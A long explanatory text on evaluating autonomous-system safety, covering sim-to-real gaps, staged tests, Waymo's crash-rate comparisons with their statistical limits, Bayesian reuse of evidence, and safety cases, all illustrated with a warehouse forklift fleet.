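Hawkins and colleagues give three reasons for testing in simulation: tests can begin before the machine is finished, they can cover events too rare or dangerous to stage, and they cost little to repeat. The developer then has to show that the simulator represents reality well enough. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which covers robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, recommends checking this with paired simulated and real measurements instead of relying on how realistic the simulation looks.

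At the warehouse, the tester could run 200 staged tests with a dummy and reproduce each one in the simulator. The results might look like this:

| | Real forklift stops in time | Real forklift hits the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated forklift stops in time | 170 | 10 |
| Simulated forklift hits the dummy | 5 | 15 |

The simulator and the real forklift agreed in 92.5% of the tests, but the simulator failed to predict ten of the 25 real collisions (40%). *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error false confidence. The five collisions that happened only in the simulator were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but endanger nobody directly.

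A review covered 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly. Only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the vehicle passed its tests or had to hand over control. A maker who says that research has validated its simulator should therefore be able to show which outcomes the research compared.

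Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap with a small model car that had a camera and a depth sensor. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks. The researchers ran matching tests in four ways:

- entirely in simulation
- with the real car responding to simulated sensor data
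- with the real car responding to real sensor data that had simulated objects added
- entirely in reality

Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Adding simulated objects to real sensor data came closest to reality and reproduced failures that the two setups with fully simulated sensor data did not. The results may not carry over to a forklift carrying a tonne, but they are a reason to check simulated camera images as carefully as simulated brakes.

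*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a full-sized car and found that simulation could overstate or understate danger. Researchers took two cases that had failed in simulation and ran them eight times on a test track. Five of the eight runs were unsafe, including one collision. In another case, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from a pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. Repeating a single case on the track produced minimum distances from 3 to 14 metres, so one real run per case is not enough to validate a simulator.

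A simulator can also be accurate for one quantity and wrong for another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real stunt driving. The peak angle between the vehicle's heading and its direction of travel was about 85 degrees in simulation and 87.6 in reality. But the simulated sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times too high, and the simulated vehicle leaned only about a tenth as far as the real one. A forklift simulator that predicts stopping distances well might still be wrong about whether the load will fall off.

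Real tests are expensive, and simulation can help decide which ones to run. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) studied a rule for choosing which tests to repeat in reality from those the vehicle passed in simulation. A test is chosen if measurements such as the vehicle's distance from its path or the model's uncertainty were above the median. This reduces the number of physical tests, but it can miss failures that had no warning signs in simulation. At the warehouse, the tester could repeat on site the tests that were only narrowly passed in simulation, and add a few randomly chosen ones that were passed comfortably to check for failures the rule would miss.

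Paired tests can also make simulation useful for estimating a rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combined 60 paired real and simulated robot trials with many extra simulations. With a moderate correlation of 0.59 between simulated and real scores, this reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. That reduction is worthwhile, but a test that needs 30,000 real trials would still need tens of thousands.

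### A two-part test for automated cars

Liu and colleagues propose that an independent body test automated cars in two ways. The Behavioral Competency Test uses fixed scenarios, similar to a driving test for people. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results mainly for Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that the team acknowledges may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

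The competency test had 783 cases across 14 scenarios, and the researchers ran each case three times. They graded most cases by how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, compared with what human drivers do. They left out trivial cases and those in which nobody could avoid a crash. To pass a scenario, the car had to avoid a collision in every run of every case, and failing one scenario meant failing the whole test.

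Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. The table shows a selection:

| Scenario | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Pedestrian uses a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Another vehicle moves out of its lane ahead of the car | 36 | 0% | Pass |

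The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the true positions of everything around the car. The car still hit most of the pedestrians who stepped out, so a better detector would not have helped.

A pass could also hide problems. In the last scenario in the table, the car never crashed, but the researchers classed its behaviour as aggressive in 51% of runs because it left too little margin. At the crosswalk, it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone, which could annoy drivers behind it or cause a rear-end collision.

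Liu and colleagues say a car that passes every case in a scenario has the competency at a stated level of confidence, which was 95% in this study. This assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. If the 36 cases in the last scenario had been a random sample, passing them all would only show that the failure rate was below about 8%. Their own results give some reason to doubt the assumption. At one roundabout, the car got stuck only when another vehicle was in a very specific position relative to it, so it could easily have passed cases where the vehicle was close to that position.

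The researchers found Autoware's roundabout fault using the Driving Intelligence Test, which simulated complete laps of a route with traffic lights and roundabouts. They based the other vehicles' behaviour on real driving and human errors. They used importance sampling, making whichever vehicle posed the greatest danger more likely to do something dangerous, and then weighted the results to correct for this. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash once every 330 miles, compared with once every 333,000 miles for human drivers. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after the researchers reported it.

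To check the simulated traffic, the researchers compared its crash rate without the automated car, 2.93 per million miles, with the real rate of 3.00. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method adjusts the simulated human errors until the crashes match real statistics. It is also little evidence of how other drivers would respond to Autoware. Even so, the traffic model would have to be extremely inaccurate to explain a crash rate 1,000 times the human rate. The same uncertainty could reverse the conclusion for a car whose estimated crash rate was close to a human driver's.

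The estimate also excludes crashes caused by perception errors. A similar test of the forklifts would bypass the person detector, so it could not show whether the fleet meets the acceptance criterion.

On a real track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, this time using the car's own sensors. A dummy vehicle turned across the car's path in five tests, and a dummy child crossed in front of it in another five. The Tesla passed all ten. The researchers rightly describe this only as a demonstration that such tests are feasible, since even ten passes in random trials would only put the failure rate below about 26%.

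### Staged tests at the warehouse

The dummies in the track tests stood on motorised platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The warehouse could use a similar platform to move a soft dummy out from behind a rack at a set moment. But the dummy has to resemble a person to both the camera and the laser scanner. A mannequin on a wide base may be easier for the scanner to detect than two legs. To check the resemblance, the tester can park a forklift with its drive disabled, have people and the dummy stand in the same positions in turn, and compare the readings.

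The tests should also vary the conditions that the hazard analysis identified:

| Condition | Set-ups | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Standing, crouching, lying down or bending over a pallet, in clean and dirty vests | Distance at which each device first detects the dummy |
| Light | Bright aisle, 100 lux at floor level, open dock doors | Detection delay |
| Load | Empty forks, one tonne, an overhang of 10 cm | Stopping distance and any movement of the load |
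| Wear | Brakes and tyres due for replacement, scratched lens, dusty scanner window | All of the above |

Makers tend to demonstrate new machines, so the assessor should ask for tests with worn parts. Suppose a forklift's brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second when new, but by only 0.7 when worn. Its stopping distance in the aisle grows from 3 metres to about 3.9. If a person becomes visible 6 metres away, the longest acceptable detection delay falls from 1.5 seconds to about 1.1. A detector that takes 1.3 seconds would then be too slow, even though it would pass a test with new brakes.

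Some tests should go just beyond the operating domain. Low sun shining into the camera is outside that domain, so the forklift passes if it detects the sun and responds as planned, perhaps by stopping before it enters the dock. The tester should run this test with the doors opening while the forklift is already turning.

The 200 staged tests might consist of 40 set-ups with five runs each. Even if the forklifts had hit nothing, 200 independent trials would only support a failure rate below 1.5%, and runs of the same set-up are not fully independent. Staged tests can therefore check known dangers and validate the simulator, but they cannot support the 0.01% limit by themselves. They may also differ from normal working conditions in ways that are easy to overlook. On a quiet Sunday, for example, no lorries arrive, the dock floor is clean and nobody walks between the forklift and the dummy.

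Hawkins and colleagues require a log of what the testers actually did, who did it and when, including any problems and how they fixed them. Suppose a technician wipes the dusty scanner window after the third of five runs because the forklift keeps stopping. Without a note in the log, the last two runs would count as evidence that the scanner works when it is dirty.

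## What the operating record can prove

Unlike staged tests, ordinary operation involves real people behaving as they normally do. But serious accidents should be so rare that even years without one prove little. The warehouse's acceptance criterion allows the fleet to strike one person per million machine hours. The rule for trials without a failure also applies to hours, so after *n* hours without a strike, the upper limit on the hourly strike rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. To support the criterion, the fleet would have to run for three million machine hours without striking anyone, which would take 25 years.

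One year without a strike only supports a rate below 25 strikes per million hours, or three people a year. A fleet that struck an average of one person a year, eight times what the criterion allows, would still have a 37% chance of striking no one in its first year. A bad record is more informative. If the fleet struck two people in its first year, the manager could conclude that it almost certainly misses the criterion, because a fleet that met it would have less than a 1% chance of striking that many.

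A maker with identical fleets in 100 warehouses could collect three million hours in three months, just as robotaxi companies pool their records across cities. The manager would then have to ask whether the other 99 warehouses resemble this one.

### RAND's estimate and the miles driven since

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. To demonstrate a rate 20% lower than the human one, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles, and about 43 people would die over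 that distance even at the lower rate.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver inside, according to Waymo's online safety data. Waymo (2026) reported in an earlier update that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they would take more than 20 years to reach 5 billion miles.

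Passing 275 million miles does not complete RAND's test, which requires that nobody died. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths. What it does publish is a comparison of injury and airbag crashes with those of human drivers:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
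| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

### How the human benchmark works

The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and leave out freeways. Both the human and Waymo rates include every crash with the stated outcome, whoever was at fault.

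The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to correct for this. If the correction divides the reported rate by 0.68, removing it would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 and shrink Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The comparisons of serious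 injuries and airbags don't include this correction, and its omission, if anything, favours the human drivers.

The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison weights the human rates by the robotaxis' miles:

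benchmark = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

Waymo does this with small areas of each city. It cannot do the same for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates the robotaxis' advantage.

Minor crashes are harder to compare because NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting them in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). A drop in reported minor crashes after that date could simply reflect the new rule, but companies must still report every crash with an injury or a deployed airbag.

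### An interval from three crashes

Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

With so few crashes, chance could easily have made the count one or six instead of three. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. A fleet that averaged 8.77 such crashes over this distance would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and a fleet that averaged 0.62 would have the same chance of three or more. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% and 15% of the human number, so the interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

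The 95% figure is therefore less precise than it looks, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even at 8.77 crashes, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to erase Waymo's advantage. To people who say that 271 million miles is tiny compared with the trillions Americans drive each year, Waymo replies that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller record, and that a large difference shows up in fewer miles than a small one.

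The same calculation gives a much weaker result for a single city. Waymo reports a reduction of 100% in Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta record is encouraging, but on its own it does not show that robotaxis there are less likely than human drivers to have serious crashes.

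### Injuries and deaths

The evidence is much stronger for injuries than for deaths. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, compared with more than 1,000 expected, so the interval around the 82% reduction is narrow. For deaths, the company says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference.

The count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes counted can have been fatal. The count leaves out any crash for which Waymo had not yet obtained the police report. If none was fatal, the record supports a rate below 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. If one was, the bound rises to about 1.7. Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would only roughly equal RAND's human rate of 1.09. The comparison is rough because RAND's rate counts deaths rather than crashes and covers all roads.

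Waymo has also produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This makes it plausible that robotaxis will cause fewer deaths of the kinds human drivers cause. The simulations could not test for new kinds of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause, because records of human crashes would not include them.

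### What the crash rate leaves out

Much of the available research comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics have called for more independent evaluation. Waymo responds that its crash reports go to NHTSA, and that anyone can download the list and repeat the calculation. That is a good answer for the number of crashes, but the mileage still comes only from Waymo. A modest error in the mileage would not matter much to a result this large.

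The comparison does not cover freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. A car that is safer than human drivers at city intersections may not be safer at freeway speeds, so its city record should not count as evidence of freeway safety. The current cities also get almost no snow.

The record also omits dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, as Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, argues in a news report carried by the broker Webull. The Waymo car that drove past the stopped school bus in Austin added miles to the record but no crash. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a fair comparison of such behaviour would also need a human benchmark, which police crash records cannot provide. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not list untouched vehicles. If a driver swerved to avoid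 a stopped robotaxi and hit a tree, the crash would not count.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard because it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers or of taxi drivers, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. It points instead to a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment. Newer cars are a tougher comparison, but their drivers may still be drunk or distracted. The average is the right benchmark for deciding whether to replace today's drivers, but deciding whether a particular crash was preventable requires a stricter one.

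Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, when there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Empty seats can therefore explain little of the overall result, though they may contribute to the lower injury rate.

### Independent studies

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with unreported crashes differently. The three researchers took the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and incidents such as scrapes in car parks, and read the remaining 736. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three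 had to agree. They considered only 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly worth reporting.

On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers would have had to overlook about two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for its true crash rate to equal the human rate.

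The study found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence because Waymo drove about 39 million miles in 2024, over which human drivers would average about 0.4 deaths at the national rate. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, since it had to use the company's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. It still matters that people outside the company read the reports and reached a similar conclusion by another method.

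*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by examining what kinds of crashes automated cars have, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports by type and compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the human share. The share involving only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to compare.

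Shares don't measure how often a fleet crashes. If a forklift fleet cut its collisions with racks from 50 to five and its collisions with people from ten to four, the share involving people would rise from 17% to 44% although the fleet had become safer. But Jang's results fit Waymo's own breakdown, in which injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections and 97% for single vehicles but by only 48% for rear-end collisions.

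In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human-driven cars, the ratio is one to one. If automated cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, which is a reason to doubt that abrupt braking explains the ratio, at least for Waymo.

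Jang's study also shows how the companies' reports can mislead. The operators write the descriptions, and the language model's output tended to reflect their point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact area showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's output showed this in only seven. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact areas. Towing records can also mislead, because companies collect cars that cannot continue driving themselves, even if they are barely damaged. When Jang counted every towed car as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

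### Adding evidence from before operation

The 3 ÷ *n* rule leaves out what the assessor knew before the machine started work. It gives the same answer for a forklift with thoroughly tested safeguards as for one whose maker tested nothing. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible accident rate, together called the prior, and updating these probabilities with the record. But when accidents are very rare, the record changes the probabilities only slowly, so the conclusion depends heavily on a prior that nobody can fully justify.

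Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. The assessor states a target rate ε, which is stricter than the limit *p* to be demonstrated, and a confidence θ that the machine already meets the target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a record without failures, this prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and all the remaining probability on a rate just above *p*, where a clean record has the most difficulty ruling it out. After *n* clean hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

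confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the forklifts, the limit is one strike per million hours. Suppose the engineers aimed for one in ten million. The clean operation needed for 95% confidence then depends on how confident the assessor was in that target beforehand:

| Confidence in the target before operation | Clean hours needed | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830,000 | 7 |
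| 50% | 3.3 million | 27 |
| 10% | 5.7 million | 48 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths on the road, using a target of 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that automated cars meet that target, the cars need 69 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers, instead of RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, they need 476 million. RAND's 95% confidence means that cars worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

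Strong prior confidence can therefore save the warehouse 18 years, so it is tempting to claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be as safe as intended. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems without learned components, because engineers can verify those by established methods. At the warehouse, those subsystems would be the scanner and the program that limits speed. An assessor who has just found that both the camera and the scanner miss people bending over pallets has no basis for 90% prior confidence.

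The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the target, however long the machine runs without failure, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it performs better than the target. A failure greatly increases the amount of operation needed. In one example, which has a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, a single death raises the distance needed to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A Bayesian calculation that started by treating all rates as equally likely would need only 1.15 billion miles.

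### Evidence from another place or version

Crash rates differ considerably between cities, even for one company's cars. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examined 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Most such reports concern crashes far less serious than those in Waymo's headline comparison. The paper uses a method that insurers developed for setting prices when a customer has only a short history:

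estimate = *Z* × the city's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × the average rate

The weight *Z* grows with the city's own mileage:

| City | Crashes per million miles | Weight *Z* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even for Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, the city's own record contributes less than half of the estimate. The weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own rate counts as much as the average. Austin is also the exception in the study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's crash rate there was 4% higher than human drivers', according to the report on Webull, but Teoh said the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

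Jang then forecast crash rates for three cities outside the data, giving more weight to cities in the data with similar roads, populations and crash histories. The range for Denver, which resembles Austin and Phoenix, was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. For Miami it was 0.05 to 11.3, so the highest plausible rate was more than 200 times the lowest. An insurer could hardly use a range that wide to set a price, let alone to judge whether the cars were safe enough.

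The middle values of the forecasts also need caution. They lie between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the rate in any of the four existing cities, probably because the model attributes much of the observed crash rate to the main software version and leaves that effect out of the forecasts. The learned measure of similarity predicted a left-out city no better than treating all cities alike. Jang estimates that it would take about 12 cities to show an advantage over a simpler measure.

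A written judgement that the new place is no more dangerous can make old evidence more useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds such a judgement to conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the remaining 10% doubt about that judgement.

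The benefit also depends strongly on that confidence, which the assessor cannot calculate from the 14% and 9%. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no worse, the car needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the strong prior confidence in the design applied only to the first city.

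The same calculation applies to a new software version on the same streets. Public data are little help because Jang found only three versions in the reports, and one accounted for about 99% of the crashes. Waymo combines all its versions in one record, arguing that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by version would leave too few for a firm result. Combining them is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but it does not show that the latest version is as safe as the others. If the forklift maker retrains the person detector, earlier clean hours support the new version only as far as the assessor can justify believing that it is no worse than the old one.

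If the warehouse records errors separately for each place, an assessor can often judge a new site better than by relying on an overall judgement. The assessor can weight the miss rates for the aisles and the dock by the new site's share of encounters in each, as in the earlier example of a busier dock. This assumes that the new dock has similar light and that people there bend over pallets about as often. If the new site has a cold store, the assessor can't calculate a miss rate for it from the old record, which includes no encounters in a cold store.

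## Writing the safety case and having it judged

By this stage the assessor has an operating domain for the forklifts, a list of hazardous scenarios, requirements for the detector, test results and perhaps an operating record. A safety case connects these in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the fleet is safe enough for this warehouse. Writing the argument down lets someone else follow it and look for flaws.

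The argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the machine is safe enough. It is supported by narrower claims that together imply it, and these are split further until each is narrow enough to rest directly on evidence, such as a test report. Wolny and colleagues, two of whom work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), point out that a step from lower claims to a higher one may hold only under certain assumptions. If an assumption is wrong, the higher claim can be false even when every lower claim is true.

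### A short safety case for the forklifts

Hawkins and colleagues offer a pattern for the top of the tree. It splits the main claim in two: the machine is safe inside its operating domain, and it remains safe outside it. For the inside half, the developer argues that the list of hazardous scenarios is good enough, that a set of operating rules deals with every scenario on it, and that the machine follows those rules. Applied to the warehouse, with the original scanner, the pattern might produce this:

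| Claim | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The fleet is safe enough for this warehouse | Claims 1 and 2 | "Safe enough" means at most 0.12 people struck a year, with all reasonable precautions taken |
| 1. It is safe inside its operating domain | Claims 1.1 to 1.4 | The written domain matches the site |
| 1.1 The list of hazardous scenarios is good enough | Searches by two teams; accident reports from other warehouses | The teams worked independently |
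| 1.2 Stopping for anyone in the path prevents harm in the listed scenarios | Simulations and expert review | Forklifts stop only in safe places |
| 1.3 The detector misses at most 0.2% of people | 2,400 trials with at most one miss | The trials match the site's mix of encounters |
| 1.4 The scanner misses about 1% of people | Tests of the scanner alone | The scanner's misses are independent of the detector's (weak point) |
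| 2. It remains safe outside its operating domain | Claims 2.1 and 2.2 | The developer has considered every way of leaving the domain |
| 2.1 The forklifts recognise that they have left | Tests with low sun, standing water and unescorted visitors | Visitors use the entrance with the badge reader |
| 2.2 They then respond safely | Tests of each planned response | Nobody overrides the response |

The weak point is enough to defeat the whole case. Suppose a fifth of the detector's misses are people bending over pallets, and the scanner misses them too. The fleet would then strike about 1.2 people a year, ten times the limit in claim 0. The miss rates in claims 1.3 and 1.4 could still both be correct, so repeating either device's tests would not reveal the error.

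Hawkins and colleagues mark points like this in their diagrams and require a separate confidence argument for each, giving the reasons to believe that part of the case. Here, the argument would need evidence from both devices together. With 60 camera misses a year and one person in ten failing to get clear, the scanner may miss at most 2% of the people the camera misses. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, supporting that figure takes 150 camera misses, with the scanner detecting the person each time. Collecting them in ordinary operation would take two and a half years and require a separate camera to watch for people both devices missed. Staged tests are quicker, but the tester has to know which situations to stage.

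The pattern covers only a single machine, and only the work done before it enters service. The warehouse therefore needs to add claims about machines in service and about the fleet as a whole, for instance that a network failure cannot leave several forklifts blocking the fire exit.

### What UL 4600 asks an assessor to check

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, published by the American standards organisation UL. It focuses on road vehicles, but other industries can adapt its general framework. Wolny and colleagues describe its main purpose as ensuring that a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. It sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose a safety target and defend it.

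The assessor checks the safety case against long lists of topics and known pitfalls. Some items are mandatory, while the developer may leave out others with a good reason. For the forklifts, the assessor would check that the case covers sensor faults, maintenance, foreseeable misuse and people who have never seen a driverless machine. The assessor would also check that each claim is supported by an argument and evidence, and that the developer has a way to find out whether the assumptions hold once the forklifts are in use. Compliance with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 can serve as part of the evidence.

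Such lists are most useful for preventing omissions and less useful when the case covers a topic badly. The forklift maker could include a heading on shared causes, state under it that a camera and a laser work on different physical principles, and cite both data sheets. The case would look complete, but the worker bending over his pallet would still be in danger. Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that following such guidance can hardly guarantee a strong argument, or one that an official assessor will accept.

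### Three criticisms and how far the replies meet them

People who set out to show that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson, the safety engineer behind STPA, has long criticised safety cases on this ground. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows how this can happen. The patrol aircraft, which had a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved in the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

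Diagrams can also make weak evidence look strong, because a box supported by 2,400 trials is the same size as a box supported by one engineer's opinion. A reader who checks the boxes one at a time could also approve every one without noticing how much the small doubts add up to. If the top claim requires ten lower claims to be true, the assessor is 95% confident of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the confidence in all ten is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

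The third criticism is that nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Wolny and colleagues quote Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who in a 2021 paper called the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". All three also worked on the SACE guidance, so even supporters of the method concede this point. Wolny and colleagues reply that the same is true of many methods in software and dependability engineering, because good experiments are laborious and expensive. That explains the lack of evidence, but it doesn't show that a safety case would reduce injuries in a warehouse.

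Supporters have practical answers to the first two criticisms. Whoever writes the case can record each doubt next to the claim it threatens and keep it open until evidence settles it. For claim 1.4, the entry might read: "Both devices may miss a person bending over a pallet. They have not yet been tested together." An independent challenger can look for a sequence of events that makes the top claim false. The challenger should have access to the raw test data, be able to order new tests, and not report to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. Explicit confidence arguments address the criticism of the diagrams, because the writer has to explain how strong each piece of evidence is and what would follow if it were wrong.

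These answers seem sound, but they are largely untested. A team can choose to record only harmless doubts, and a challenger who has reviewed the same maker's machines for ten years may stop finding problems. The better reason to write a safety case is that without one, the argument for safety is usually not written down. If the manager buys the forklifts because the detector scored 99.9% and the scanner has a certificate, the manager is still assuming that the two devices fail independently, but no reviewer can see that assumption.

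According to Wolny and colleagues, safety cases are rare in the machinery industry, and neither ISO 13849 nor IEC 61508 considers them. They found no detailed published example for AI in machinery, so they propose developing one publicly and inviting anyone to challenge its arguments.

### Yes, no, or yes with restrictions

The assessor can start with the claims that the top claim depends on, and check how strong the evidence is for each. If the evidence is strong enough for all of them, the assessor should accept the safety case. If an essential claim is false or unsupported, the assessor should look for a restriction that makes the claim unnecessary, and reject the case if there isn't one. Failure to show that the machine is safe is enough reason to reject the case, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The assessor should say whether the machine was found to be dangerous or only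 not shown to be safe, because the maker can supply missing evidence by testing.

As the forklifts' case stands, the answer for the whole warehouse is no. A restriction could rescue most of the project. If people and forklifts never use the loading dock at the same time, the 12 shared misses a year disappear. In the aisles the detector misses about 29 people a year. Provided that joint tests find no shared cause there, the expected number of people struck is:

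29.4 × 0.01 × 0.1 = about 0.03 a year

That is a quarter of the limit. The approval should state who keeps people out of the dock, what happens if somebody enters, and what would lift the restriction, such as a second scanner at chest height and joint tests showing that it detects bending workers.

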